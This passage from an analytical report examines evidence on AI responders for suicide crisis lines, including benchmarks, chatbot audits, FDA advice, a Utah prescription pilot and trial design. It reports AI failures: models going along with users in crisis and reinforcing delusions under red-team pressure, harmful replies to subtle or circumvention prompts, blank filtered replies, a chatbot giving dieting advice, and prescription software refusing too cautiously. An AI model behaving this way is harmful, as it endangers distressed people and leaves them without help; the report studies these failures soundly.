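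In the third experiment, 247 readers rated the AI's replies 4.08 out of 5 for compassion and the crisis volunteers' replies 3.47. Among readers who did not know who had written each reply, the gap was 0.83 points, and they preferred the AI's reply 74% of the time. Knowing who had written each reply reduced the gap by more than half, to 0.38 points, and lowered the preference for the AI's reply to 62%.

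However, the study compared GPT-4 with only five people. Having 247 readers makes the comparison more precise, but five people are too few to show much about crisis counselors in general. Also, half of the accounts described happy events. The crisis volunteers scored no higher than ordinary people whom the researchers had picked for writing warm replies, so the task probably made little use of crisis training.

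Readers' ratings also leave out most of a counselor's job. A reader can judge whether a reply sounds kind, but not whether the person in distress would then have mentioned the pills in the bathroom. Nobody in these experiments had to ask about suicide, assess the answer or agree on a safety plan. The ASIST trial suggests that empathy ratings can miss what helps callers.

Ovsyannikova and colleagues describe an earlier study in which recipients rated the replies they received. They felt more heard by AI-written replies, but less heard if they believed an AI had written them. When the labels were truthful, they felt equally heard by the AI and by humans. The result with truthful labels is more relevant to an automated responder, which would have to be honest about being an AI, although the recipients were not in a suicidal crisis.

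### DistressBench: 718 short conversations

Simulated conversations test what a model writes when someone discloses a crisis. The largest such test is *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026), from the data company Scale AI. Licensed clinicians and crisis counselors wrote the user's side of its 718 English conversations, which cover 23 kinds of distress, including suicide planning, the aftermath of an attempt, psychosis and eating disorders. The user sends one message in 299 of the conversations and three in nearly all the others. The user's messages are fixed in advance. The model writes every reply, but only the last one counts toward the score.

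Each conversation has its own checklist of 6 to 20 things that a good reply should do. An AI model drafted most of the checklists, and clinicians then reworded 88.5% of the drafted items and added many more. They also gave each item a weight from 1 to 20 according to its importance in that conversation. The score for a conversation is:

score = total weight of the items the reply satisfies ÷ total weight of all items

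Suppose a checklist has three items: giving the number of a crisis line (weight 18), acknowledging the user's pain (12) and suggesting a way to calm down (10). A reply that does the first two scores 30 ÷ 40, or 75%. Each model's overall score is its average across all 718 conversations, each run three times.

Three AI models judge whether a reply satisfies each checklist item, and the majority decides. Rein and colleagues compared the models' verdicts with those of three clinicians on 75 of the conversations. The models' verdicts agreed with the clinicians' at a kappa of 0.73, while the clinicians agreed with one another at 0.64. The models therefore apply the checklists about as reliably as clinicians do, though this does not show that the checklists contain the right items.

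The researchers tested 25 models, including GPT-5.6, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 3.7 Flash. Their makers have since released newer models. Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 came first with 88.4%, the median model scored 71.4%, and an older Meta model, Llama 4 Maverick, came last with 41.2%. Muse Spark 1.2 satisfied every item in 40.4% of conversations, and the median model did so in 2.3%. Meta, whose models took the top three places, bought a large stake in Scale AI in 2025, but the top five stayed in the same order when the researchers repeated the scoring with judges from three other companies.

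| What the checklist items asked for | Median model | Best model |
|---|---|---|
| No shaming or lecturing | 98.2% | 99.2% |
| No harmful suggestions | 94.5% | 97.0% |
| Compassion | 85.2% | 96.9% |
| Recognizing the distress | 82.5% | 93.3% |
| Suitable crisis resources | 70.3% | 86.6% |
| De-escalation, or practical steps to reduce distress | 46.0% | 74.6% |
| A statement that the AI is not a clinician | 8.3% | 84.6% |

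The models rarely wrote anything harmful and usually sounded kind. They did much worse at helping the user calm down, which is a large part of a counselor's work. The low scores in the last row matter less, because the drafting software put such an item in every checklist and a crisis line could make the statement in its greeting.

Rein and colleagues also found that in 35.3% of the conversations where a model had fully recognized the crisis, its final reply still missed at least one resource-related action that the clinicians had asked for, such as naming a specific service. Even for the best model, the rate was 15.9%.

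The 35.3% rate of missed actions overstates how often models left people without a route to human help. The researchers examined 200 of the conversations with a missed action and found that the model offered some route to human help in 94.5% of them. The remaining 5.5% works out to about 2% of all conversations in which a model recognized the crisis (0.353 × 0.055). In other cases, the model had given a crisis number earlier but did not repeat it in its last reply.

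Giving out a hotline number is also a poor test of an automated responder on 988, which would need to transfer the caller or send an ambulance to the right address. Even for ordinary chatbots, it is uncertain whether referrals help. In *Chatbot Safety*, the psychiatrist Thomas Insel mentions one study of whether users follow such advice. About a third said they would, but nobody checked how many did.

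The scores hardly changed with urgency, averaging 70.5% when users were thinking about harming themselves and 71.9% when they were already doing so. A crisis line would want a responder to be most reliable during an attempt.

Claude Fable 5 left the final reply blank in 7.5% of attempts, apparently because a filter blocked it. This happened in 34.2% of attempts at conversations about escalating agitation but 0.8% of those about suicide planning. The researchers could not tell whether the filter belonged to Anthropic, which makes the model, or to the service they used to access it. Blank replies fell to 1.7% with the next version, Fable 5.1. A crisis line that bought a model would need to know about every such filter, because a distressed person who gets no reply may take it as a rejection.

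### Why 98.7% is not a human score

The clinicians who wrote DistressBench's reference replies could see the checklist as they wrote, and most of them were editing a draft that an AI model had written from it. Their replies scored 98.7%, which shows that the checklists can be satisfied but not that people are well ahead of the best model. No working counselors answered the same messages without seeing the checklists, so nobody knows whether they would score above or below the median model.

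Human crisis counselors might well score below Muse Spark 1.2 on this test, partly because longer replies tended to score higher. Muse Spark 1.2's replies had a median length of 747 words, compared with 320 across all the models, and it fell from first place to seventh when the researchers adjusted for length. The adjustment may be too harsh, since useful content such as a safety plan takes up space. But a person in acute distress may not read 747 words on a phone, and a text counselor would normally send a sentence or two and wait for an answer.

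The checklists also reward doing everything at once, whereas the counselors in Cox and colleagues' study shifted gradually toward problem-solving over about 31 turns. A counselor who was still listening at the third message would lose points on DistressBench for not yet offering steps or resources, even if the conversation was going well.

Clinicians' overall opinions give the scores only weak support. Rein and colleagues asked the three clinicians whether they would send each final reply. The replies they would send satisfied 66.5% of the items by their own marking, compared with 58.2% for the replies they would not send. The clinicians also barely agreed about which replies to send (kappa of about 0.05). If experts disagree this much about a single message, it is hard to interpret a high score as good care. Whether a high score predicts any benefit to callers is a separate question.

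The test may also understate what a purpose-built responder could do. The models had only a standard instruction to act as a helpful assistant. In a follow-up experiment, the researchers showed models two replies, one of their own that had failed an item and another that satisfied it. The models usually picked the satisfactory reply when they were given the item's wording, but tended to choose their own when they weren't. Most of the lost points may therefore reflect how the models weigh competing aims, which a developer can try to change with instructions and training.

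### Longer conversations

Few DistressBench conversations go beyond three messages from the user. *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk* (Judd, Vaz and colleagues, 2025) used conversations with seven. In the study, 43 US therapists and trainees played fictional clients in July 2025, disclosing one new risk factor in each message, such as hopelessness or a past suicide attempt. They talked to OLMo-2-32b, a fully open model from the Allen Institute for AI, and labeled 829 of its replies.

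The model nearly always expressed empathy and advised the user to seek support, but it named a specific service in only 41% of replies. It invited the user to keep talking in 14% of replies, and did so less often as the conversation went on. When the user disclosed past self-harm, the estimated chance of an invitation was about 5% in reply to the first message and 0.8% in reply to the seventh. Meanwhile, the model became more likely to acknowledge the risk. A user could reasonably feel less welcome to keep talking as he revealed more.

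The study cannot show that disclosing risk caused the withdrawal. Each message added exactly one risk factor, so the number of risk factors always matched the number of messages. The model might have stopped issuing invitations in any conversation of that length, even one that involved no risk. A comparison in which some clients disclosed nothing new would have separated the two explanations.

Sentio's *Are Large Language Models Clinically Safe in Mental Health Crises* compared six models in 2025 and found that Claude and Grok 3 consistently invited further conversation (in 83% of cases), while the other four rarely or never did. Sentio, a university that trains therapists, leaves open which approach is better. A chatbot that keeps talking may help someone hold on until a person can take over, but if it can do little itself, it may be safer for it to stop and firmly direct them to other people.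 On a crisis line, stopping would make sense only if a counselor was ready to take over.

AI systems can fail badly in much longer conversations. Alongside DistressBench, Rein and colleagues published 20 conversations of about 40 exchanges each, in which testers tried to make Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite misbehave. They succeeded in 18. The most common failure, in 15 conversations, was going along with the user in a crisis instead of intervening. In 10, the model reinforced delusions or other signs of psychosis. Real callers are not trying to make the model fail, so these results do not show how often it would fail on a crisis line. But someone who insists for an hour that his family would be better off without him may put similar pressure on it.

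### Simulated users who react

VERA-MH, a test from the mental health company Spring Health, has a second AI model play the user, because a fixed script cannot show how a user would respond to a bad reply. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026) compared the test's automated ratings with those of clinicians. The researchers generated 90 conversations with GPT-4o, GPT-5 and a preview version of Gemini 3 Pro, using ten user profiles with different levels of suicide risk and openness about it. Three clinicians rated each conversation on five aspects of safety.

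The clinicians' ratings agreed with one another at 0.77 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. An AI judge agreed with the clinicians' consensus at 0.81. These figures are good, but some of the disagreements were serious. The clinicians' most common disagreement was between "best practice" and "high potential for harm." The four AI judges tested missed between 15% and 23% of the cases that the clinicians had rated harmful by consensus. All six clinicians worked for Spring Health and may have shared its habits of judgment, so the test still needs outside raters.

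Clinicians faulted the chatbots for overlooking signs of risk in only 1.5% of ratings. But in 53% of ratings, they found that the chatbot had failed to establish whether the user was having suicidal thoughts or was currently unsafe. In the audit of 14 US centers, counselors similarly did not ask 51% of callers about suicide. The two figures are not equivalent, because most of the simulated users showed signs of risk and many of the callers may not have, but both chatbots and counselors often left out the same basic question. The chatbots had no crisis instructions, and an explicit instruction to ask might fix much of this, though the study did not test one.

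The clinicians gave the simulated users an average of only 2.9 out of 5 for how realistically they communicated. They also rated many users as more or less open about suicide than the researchers had intended, which matters because guarded users are the hardest to assess. *VERA-MH* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2026) describes how early versions of the simulated user wrote several tidy paragraphs at a time and thanked the chatbot profusely. The newer version has 100 profiles, writes shorter messages and can end the chat when it is no longer useful, and many of these conversations now end in apparent frustration.

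This is an improvement, since real callers also give up. But VERA-MH rates only the text of the chatbot's replies, and not any arrangement for passing the user to a human outside the conversation, which could be the most important safeguard on a crisis line. It also treats every conversation as new, so it does not test whether a responder would handle someone's fifth call in a week differently from the first.

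### Users who are really at risk

Many people in serious danger already talk to chatbots. Bentley and colleagues cite an OpenAI report that about 1.2 million people a week indicate a suicide plan or intent in conversations with ChatGPT. The 988 Lifeline receives fewer contacts than that in a month, though ChatGPT has users worldwide. The figure doesn't show what happened to these people afterwards.

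Some of the most detailed monitoring data come from Ash, a psychological support chatbot made by the company Slingshot. According to Insel, Slingshot used an AI judge to search 20,000 real conversations and flagged 800 as high-risk for suicide or self-harm. Ash's own safety software had already caught 456 of them. Clinicians reviewed the rest and found that 80 were high-risk. Ash had responded appropriately to the crisis in 77 of those, even though the software had missed them, and failed in the other three, which Insel reports as 0.38% of the 800.

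The result is encouraging, but the failure rate depends on the AI judge having found all the dangerous conversations. The clinicians did not review the 19,200 conversations that it did not flag. If even one in a thousand of those was high-risk, about 19 more dangerous conversations went unreviewed. Ash might have responded well in most of them, but three more failures would double the total. Insel acknowledges that the judge may have missed cases. The data also do not show whether any of these users later harmed themselves, which could happen even after an appropriate response.

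Slingshot also compared Ash with several versions of ChatGPT, using prompts about suicide, eating disorders and substance abuse. Both did well on direct questions about suicide. On subtler prompts, ChatGPT 5.2 produced harmful responses 42% of the time and Ash 6%. When testers also tried to get around the safeguards, Ash's rate rose to 12%. A chatbot built for distressed users could plausibly do better than a general one, but Slingshot was comparing its own product with a rival's, so the results need independent confirmation.

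Clinical trials of therapy chatbots provide a different kind of evidence because they follow people for weeks. In a 2025 trial, Dartmouth researchers compared their chatbot Therabot with a waiting list. Staff monitored the messages and stepped in over safety concerns such as suicidal thoughts, so the results describe a supervised chatbot. The participants had signed up for a course of treatment, which is very different from texting a crisis line. A waiting list is also much easier to outperform than a trained counselor.

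### No published trial on a crisis line

No published study appears to have tested an automated responder in place of counselors on a live crisis line. Services may have run small pilots without reporting them, especially outside the English-speaking world. *Exploring Applications of Artificial Intelligence in the Crisis Line Sector* (Crawford, Earle and colleagues, 2026) is the published plan for a review that should give a fuller picture of how crisis lines use AI.

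Evidence is most lacking for phone calls, which made up about two-thirds of 988 contacts in September 2025. SIRI-2, DistressBench and VERA-MH all use text. A responder on the phone would also have to cope with crying, slurred speech, a second voice in the room, and silences that might mean the caller is thinking or has passed out. Protocall's trial of voice-based AI does not address this, because its software never speaks to a caller.

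Voice systems are moving into work related to crisis counseling. Fierce Healthcare's *Limbic launches voice AI agent to help behavioral health orgs* describes a system that answers the phone for US mental health providers and helps new patients get into care, starting with overflow calls. The system handles intake, not crisis counseling, but some callers will be suicidal. Providers could learn a good deal about automated crisis response by recording how often suicidal people call, how quickly the system transfers them to a person, and whether they are still on the line when someone answers.

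## What an automated substitute would have to prove

Without a published trial on a live crisis line, a center that replaced its counselors with an automated responder today would be guessing at the result. People who take the evidence-first view would allow software to answer calls only after someone has shown that callers do as well with it as with counselors. They think whoever wants to replace the counselors must provide that proof.

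### Who carries the burden of proof

The burden of proof should fall on the organization that proposes the change, because callers cannot compare services beforehand and may be in no state to notice a bad reply. The organization also often stands to save money, which gives it a reason to read weak evidence generously. The change is hard to reverse as well. The National Eating Disorders Association ended up without its helpline or its chatbot, and a center that has dismissed its counselors must recruit and train new ones before it can go back.

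Supporters of automation can fairly object that human crisis lines never met this standard. No randomized trial in Hoffberg and colleagues' review compared a call with no call, and the federal government spent $1.6 billion building up 988 without such a trial. If officials in 1962 had insisted on one, the Los Angeles center might never have opened its round-the-clock line. On this argument, holding machines to a higher standard than people preserves existing practice without protecting callers.

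The objection is valid against requiring an automated responder to prove that it saves lives, since nobody has proved this of counselors. But a head-to-head comparison would require only that the responder match the service callers already have, and it would also produce better evidence about counselors. The Los Angeles line is also an imperfect precedent, because it gave people in crisis someone to call at night without taking a counselor away from anyone. Its history supports letting an automated responder try to help people whom no counselor would have reached, but not taking a counselor away from a caller who would have had one.

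Delay also does harm if an automated responder is better than the counselors at a weak center, because every year of testing leaves that center's callers with worse help. The burden of proof should therefore depend on what callers stand to lose. It can be fairly light for a texter who would otherwise wait 12 minutes, but should be heavy for a caller who would otherwise reach a well-trained counselor in half a minute.

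### What regulators have asked for

The most relevant official advice concerns medical devices and comes from a US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) advisory committee that met on November 6, 2025, to discuss generative AI for mental health. The FDA asked the committee to consider a hypothetical prescription app, built on a language model, for an adult with major depression who is not in therapy. According to the FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025), the committee wanted developers to compare such an app with something stronger than a waiting list, exclude as few patients as possible, and measure daily functioning as well as symptoms. It also wanted to know how often the app misses a safety problem and wanted testing to begin under a clinician's supervision.

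The committee was more cautious about versions that people could use without a doctor. Members thought current AI systems could not reliably detect suicidality, which a 988 responder would need to do with nearly a quarter of callers. FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025) adds that independent investigators should conduct the trials, which might need to show that an autonomous device performs as well as one with human involvement. Nicholas Jacobson, whose Dartmouth team built Therabot, cautioned the committee against expecting perfection and compared these systems to autonomous vehicles, which are judged against human performance.

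In August 2026, FDA published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, which outlines a way to evaluate AI devices that resembles the training and licensing of doctors. A device would first take standardized tests and then undergo a more realistic check. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) lists the options for that check: running the device on real patients' past inputs, "shadow deployment" (the device produces answers that nobody uses in care), sessions with people trained to play patients, review by clinicians, or a prospective study. FDA left the sample sizes open and asked for advice on them.

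The more independently the software acts and the more harm a wrong output could do, the more evidence it would need. An automated responder that handled every call alone would rank near the top on both. For open-ended answers, FDA suggests that the software could be compared with either the consensus of a panel of qualified clinicians or "a median clinician in practice" (as quoted in Innolitics, *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper*, 2026). On a crisis line, these standards could be very different, because an expert panel would presumably ask every caller about suicide, while counselors in the 2007 audit did so with only about half.

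None of this binds anyone yet. FDA states that its discussion paper is not even draft guidance, and the law firm Covington thinks formal policy could be months or years away (*FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, 2026). *Is AI Therapy FDA Approved?* (Moen, 2026), a page from an app maker, reports that FDA had authorized no generative AI product for a mental health condition as of late September 2026.

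The committee's test case was a depression app, not a crisis line, and FDA might not treat an automated responder as a medical device. That depends largely on whether the maker intends it to treat or prevent a disease or condition, and a vendor could describe its product as emotional support. Covington notes that the discussion paper does not settle which functions count as devices. The 988 network's standards for crisis lines cover what counselors must do, but don't appear to specify what evidence would justify replacing counselors with software. A careful center would have to write much of its own standard, borrowing from FDA's advice where it fits.

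### Stating the claim

The center would need to begin with the exact claim, since "the responder works" could mean at least two things.

| | Overflow | Full replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | People who would have waited or given up do better | Callers do no worse than with a counselor |
| Comparator | The usual wait, including redialing and backup centers | Counselors at the same center on the same shifts |
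| Passing result | Clearly better than waiting | Worse by less than a margin fixed in advance |
| Side effect to watch | The responder takes contacts that counselors would have answered | People stop contacting the line |

A result for one claim does not carry over to the other.

The center should also name its main outcome before the trial starts, or it will be tempted to pick whichever outcome looks best once the results are in. For full replacement, a reasonable choice is whether suicidal thoughts return within about two weeks, because researchers have already measured this among callers to human counselors. This measure is imperfect because a good call may leave the thoughts in place, so the trial should also count suicide attempts, emergency visits and deaths. Changes during the conversation are also worth recording, but the system shouldn't pass on those alone.

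Callers should be told that they are talking to software, as the FDA committee recommended for its hypothetical app, and the trial has to include the effect of telling them. If one caller in ten hangs up after the announcement and the researchers count only people who went on to have a conversation, the results will omit callers who got no help because the service was automated. Those callers should be counted in the automated service's group. Hiding the fact that the responder is software would avoid this problem, but the trial would then be testing a service that no honest crisis line could offer.

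Even a well-run trial of individual callers cannot detect people who hear about the automation and never call, because researchers assign callers only after they make contact. A network could measure that loss by introducing the automated system at different centers on randomly chosen dates and tracking whether contacts from each area fall.

### How much worse is acceptable

The margin is the hardest number to choose. Suppose a center would accept an automated responder if the share of suicidal callers whose suicidal thoughts return rises by less than five percentage points. With counselors, that share was 40.8% among the callers Gould and colleagues interviewed, so the limit would be 45.8%. Counselors at 988 answer about 414,000 calls a month. If 23% of those calls come from people with recent suicidal thoughts, a five-point increase would mean that the thoughts return after nearly 4,800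 more calls every month.

A deeper problem is that nobody knows how much crisis lines help. Researchers normally set the margin well below the known benefit of the existing treatment, so that a new treatment can't pass unless it keeps most of that benefit. Suppose talking to a counselor lowers the share of callers with recurring thoughts by three points, from 43.8% to 40.8%. A responder that did nothing would then be three points worse than a counselor, which is inside the five-point margin. In a trial with about 2,000 callers in each group, it would pass about a quarter of the time.

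A smaller margin reduces the risk but requires a much larger trial. Another remedy is to measure what counselors contribute. On an overloaded text line, where some people must wait anyway, the center could choose at random which texters of similar apparent risk reach a counselor first. Comparing the earlier and later groups would show the effect of reaching a counselor sooner. This is only part of a counselor's benefit, but it would give the margin some basis.

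Transfers to counselors can also hide a difference in how well the responder helps callers. Suppose callers who talk only to the responder end up seven points worse off, but the service quickly passes 30% of its callers to a counselor, who helps them as much as usual. The gap across everyone assigned to the responder is then 0.7 × 7 = 4.9 points, just inside the margin. This is a fair result for the whole service, including its counselors, but it would be a misleading basis for cutting those counselors the following year.

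### The trouble with surrogates

Outcome trials are slow, so vendors will want to rely on surrogate measures, such as benchmark scores. Referrals show why this is risky. DistressBench lowers a model's score for missing a referral that clinicians asked for, yet among the 437 suicidal callers to the Lifeline, those who received a referral did no better on any outcome the researchers examined.

The interviews can't show that referrals are useless, or that the benchmark is wrong to penalize models for omitting them. The callers who got referrals may have been worse off to begin with, and they had only about two weeks to act on them. The interviews also grouped very different kinds of referral together, from reading out a clinic's number to staying on the line until the clinic has booked an appointment.

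The benchmark can't show that referrals help either. Its score measures how closely a reply matches what clinicians think it should contain, and simulated users don't go on to contact a clinic or attend an appointment. The omissions also vary in seriousness. Rein and colleagues report that when a model had recognized the crisis but missed a requested action, its final reply offered no route to human help in 18% of cases.

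An experiment could settle whether booking an appointment during the call helps more than giving the caller a number. The service could randomly assign callers who want further care to one or the other. Clinic records would show who attended, and interviews three months later would show whether callers' suicidal thoughts had eased. If booking helped more, a benchmark could give credit for booking an appointment instead of for any mention of a clinic.

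Empathy ratings and other scores can stand in for caller outcomes only if raising the score improves those outcomes. A correlation between the two isn't enough, because a vendor could raise its score by adding a list of clinics to every reply without helping any callers. These scores are more useful for rejecting systems that fail in unacceptable ways, such as encouraging a suicide attempt or sending a blank reply to a person who has taken an overdose. A high score qualifies a system for the next round of testing.

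### How many callers a trial needs

The size of a non-inferiority trial depends on how common the outcome is and how small a difference the researchers want to rule out. Suppose they accept a 2.5% risk of passing a responder that is worse by the full margin, and want a 90% chance of passing one that is truly as good as a counselor. The usual formula for the number of callers in each group is:

n = 2 × p × (1 − p) × 10.5 ÷ d²

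Here *p* is the share of callers who have the outcome with a counselor, *d* is the margin, and 10.5 comes from the two error rates. For recurring suicidal thoughts and a five-point margin, the formula gives 2 × 0.408 × 0.592 × 10.5 ÷ 0.05², or about 2,030.

| Outcome | Assumed rate with counselors | Increase to rule out | Callers needed per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suicidal thoughts return | 40.8% | 10 points | 510 |
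| Suicidal thoughts return | 40.8% | 5 points | 2,030 |
| Suicidal thoughts return | 40.8% | 3 points | 5,640 |
| Serious harm | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 21,000 |
| Death within a month | 1 in 4,000 | 1 in 4,000 | 84,000 |

These figures include only callers whose outcome the researchers learn, and are based on the assumption that the automated responder is exactly as good as a counselor. If it is one point worse, still well inside a five-point margin, the trial needs about 3,200 callers per group instead of 2,030. If researchers assign whole shifts or centers instead of individual callers, the trial needs even more, because callers to the same center tend to be alike.

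Follow-up is the bigger obstacle. If only 35% of callers complete the later interview, as in the 2007 study of suicidal callers, the trial must enroll 2,030 ÷ 0.35 = 5,800 callers per group, or 11,600 in all. Enrolling more callers restores the sample size but doesn't remove the bias from missing interviews. Suppose the callers who complete the interview do equally well in both groups, but those who can't be reached do worse if they spoke to the automated responder. The last column below shows how large the gap among unreached callers would have to be to make the responder five points worse overall.

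| Share who complete follow-up | Callers to enroll per group | Hidden gap that makes the responder 5 points worse |
|---|---|---|
| 35% | 5,800 | 7.7 points |
| 54% | 3,760 | 10.9 points |
| 80% | 2,540 | 25 points |

If follow-up reaches only 35% of callers, a fairly ordinary difference in outcomes among the missing callers could turn a pass into a failure, whereas at 80% the difference would have to be very large. A center with a fixed budget would do better to spend it on repeated calls, payments for interviews and links to medical records than on enrolling thousands more people who won't answer follow-up calls.

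### Harms too rare for a small trial

Some harms are too rare for a trial of this size to detect. Suppose that one caller in 1,000 comes to serious harm soon after talking to a counselor. The real figure is unknown and would depend on what counts as serious. A trial would need about 21,000 callers per group to rule out one additional case per 1,000, which would double the rate. This assumes the researchers know the counselors' rate in advance. If they had to estimate both rates from the trial and show that the system's rate was less than twice the counselors', they would need about 44,000 callers per group.

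A single small center could not reach such numbers, but 988, which often receives around 700,000 contacts a month, could. Learning what happened to each caller is harder because many are anonymous.

Vendors may offer a record such as 3,000 conversations with no serious harm. If the true rate of serious harm were 1 in 1,000, there would still be a 5% chance of seeing none in 3,000 conversations. On a line with 100,000 contacts a month, that rate would mean 100 people seriously harmed each month. As a rule of thumb, when no harm has been seen in *n* contacts, the true rate could still be as high as 3 ÷ *n*. This assumes that someone checked what happened after every conversation.

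### Callers whom an average can hide

A responder could pass a trial on its average result and still do badly with a particular group of callers. Suppose it matches counselors for 90% of callers but leaves the other 10%, perhaps people who are drunk or psychotic, 20 points worse off. The average gap would be two points, and the responder would pass a trial with 2,030 callers per arm and a five-point margin about half the time.

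Analyzing the small group separately would help only if it contained enough people. With about 200 such callers on each side, the margin of error for the difference is nearly ten points either way. Researchers would probably detect a 20-point gap but could easily miss a seven-point one. A center that wants a firm answer about teenagers, Spanish speakers or people who call every week has to recruit enough of each, and should keep counselors for any group it has not tested. The FDA committee wanted a much higher standard of evidence for people aged 21 and under. Members also worried that underserved groups might get bots while others kept human care, which is a real risk if automation reaches the worst-funded centers first.

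### Passing a caller to a human

Handoffs need their own test because missing one caller in danger can matter more than hundreds of pleasant conversations. Crisis centers classify about 3.4% of 988 calls as imminent risk, or 34 in every 1,000. A responder that recognized 90% of those 34 calls would miss three or four. If it also wrongly flagged 5% of the other calls, it would transfer about 48 callers who did not need it. A system could avoid every miss by transferring every caller, so the discussion paper, as Innolitics describes it, also treats unnecessary escalation as a failure.

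To estimate the miss rate from 300 calls at imminent risk, researchers would need about 8,800 calls in total. If the responder detected 285 of the 300, its true detection rate would probably lie between 92% and 97%. Reviewers would have to read or listen to a large random sample of the conversations that the responder classified as safe, because the missed calls would be among them.

Besides recognition, the center should measure how long each transfer takes, how many callers are still there when the counselor picks up, and how many have to repeat their whole story. At the FDA meeting, one committee member asked how to stop companies from promising human backup and then hiring too few people to provide it. Crisis lines are especially exposed to this problem because the surge that sends callers to an automated responder also leaves no counselor free to take over. A center that relies on human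 takeover must therefore hold some counselors in reserve, which uses up part of the savings expected from automation.

### Testing in stages

A center should test software in stages before running a trial in which the software talks to suicidal callers alone. Each earlier stage can expose faults while a person can still prevent most of the harm.

| Stage | Who talks to the caller | What the stage can show |
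|---|---|---|
| Simulation | No real callers take part | Missing questions, dangerous advice, blank replies |
| Shadow running, then checked replies | A counselor, who may later use the software's drafts | How often a draft would have been unsafe |
| Overflow with live takeover | The responder, until a counselor steps in | Whether callers stay, and whether transfers work |
| Randomized comparison | The responder or a counselor, by chance | Whether callers do as well afterwards |
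| Permanent audit | The responder, within the limits it has passed | Faults that appear later or under a new version |

During shadow running, reviewers compare the software's drafts, which callers never see, with what the counselor wrote. This carries little risk for callers beyond the loss of privacy, but it tests only one reply at a time. If the software would have asked a clumsy question at the third message, nobody can know how the caller would have answered, because the counselor asked a different one.

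When counselors start using the drafts, the center also has to check how carefully they review them. Someone who has approved 200 good drafts in a row may not read the next one closely. Supervisors can test this in training sessions by slipping unsafe drafts into simulated chats and counting how many the counselors catch. If counselors miss a third of them, their approval is weak protection against unsafe messages.

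The first good opportunity for a randomized trial is during a surge, when texters have to wait for a counselor. The center could randomly assign them to the usual wait or to the automated responder. Both groups would keep their place in the queue and get a counselor as soon as one is free. The center could then count how many people in each group are still there when a counselor reaches them, without having to trace anyone later.

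### Utah's experiment with prescriptions

Utah has tried a staged release in another area of health care. In January 2026 it approved a 12-month pilot in which Doctronic's software renews existing prescriptions for about 190 common drugs. A medical practitioner must authorize every request in the first phase. The company will check 10% of cases in the second phase and a random sample in the third, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. Accounts differ on the threshold for the first phase. Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* puts it at 250 patients, followed by review after the fact for the next 1,000, while Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* puts it at 250 prescriptions in each class of medication.

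The early results show why systems should be tested on real cases. At launch, Doctronic said its system matched physicians' treatment plans 99% of the time, Deseret News (2026) reported. In the pilot's first five months, reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of the renewals the software recommended. The two figures may not measure the same thing, but the second comes from the task the software actually performs. When the first physician wanted more information, a second reviewed the case, and at least one of the two approved the renewal 97% of the time. This procedure favors the software, because a second opinion sought only after a disagreement can raise the approval rate but not lower it. The reviewers were also Doctronic's own physicians, though the state has begun an independent review.

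Physicians considered 31% of the software's refusals too cautious, and Doctronic said it could adjust the system to approve more. That adjustment is sensible, but the new system would differ somewhat from the one the physicians checked. A crisis line would face the same choice if its automated responder transferred too many callers. Making the responder less cautious would save counselors' time, but the center would then have to measure again how often it missed callers in danger.

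About three months into the pilot, the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. The state also had no robust evidence of benefit, because it had left most outcome measures for later phases. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called for the pilot's immediate suspension, partly because the state had not consulted it. The advocacy group Public Citizen (2026) objected that human review becomes occasional instead of continuous in designs like this.

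A crisis line could copy the sequence but would need more cases, because the true rate of serious errors could still be 1.2%, or 12 callers in every 1,000, after 250 cases without one. A physician can take ten minutes over a renewal, and a pharmacist may catch a mistake, but a counselor has only seconds to check a live reply before the caller reads it. Utah came somewhat closer to crisis work in an earlier agreement with ElizaChat, a wellness app for teenagers. That agreement requires a protocol for passing severe cases to trusted adults, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Adopted Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Regulatory Mitigation Agreement with ElizaChat*.

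### Randomizing people in crisis

Comparing an automated responder with a counselor raises the most serious ethical problem, because some callers would get the responder even though a counselor was free to help them. The trial should start only if the earlier stages have gone well enough that informed people don't know which group will do better.

Callers in distress can't study a long consent form, but they can understand a sentence such as "You can talk to an automated system for this study, or to a counselor." Anyone who declines should reach a counselor as quickly as usual, and anyone who accepts should be able to change their mind at any point. Letting callers choose protects them but limits what the trial can prove. If half of them refuse the automated system, the results apply only to the other half, and the trial can't show how those who refused would do if the system replaced counselors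 entirely. A successful trial might therefore justify offering the system only to callers who want it, with counselors kept for everyone else.

Some callers, including many who are drunk, psychotic or very young, can't give meaningful consent. If the trial leaves them out, the center must not assume the result applies to them.

An independent board should monitor the results and be able to stop the trial. It could detect a large increase in harm but might miss a smaller one. If about 1 in 1,000 callers is expected to come to serious harm, the counselors' group would have about five cases after 5,000 callers. Fifty cases among 5,000 callers in the automated group would be an obvious reason to stop. Ten might well be chance, but the responder could also be doubling the risk. Human supervisors can step in to prevent some of these harms, and ethically they must. The trial would then test a supervised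 responder, so the center could not use the result to justify removing the supervisors.

A center that switches to software without a randomized trial, roughly as NEDA did, is still experimenting on its callers. It exposes all of them to the same uncertainty as a trial would, and learns less from it.

### Auditing after launch

NEDA's chatbot gave its dieting advice after an update that no trial had tested. According to TechTarget, Michelle Mello, a Stanford professor of health policy and law, warns that a vendor may change an AI tool significantly after a health system adopts it, without the same scrutiny. The FDA would hold a device's manufacturer responsible for the finished product, even when another company supplies the underlying model. It has also asked what contracts or technical controls could detect such changes. A crisis line would need advance notice of any update, the right to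 refuse it, and a way to go back to the previous version.

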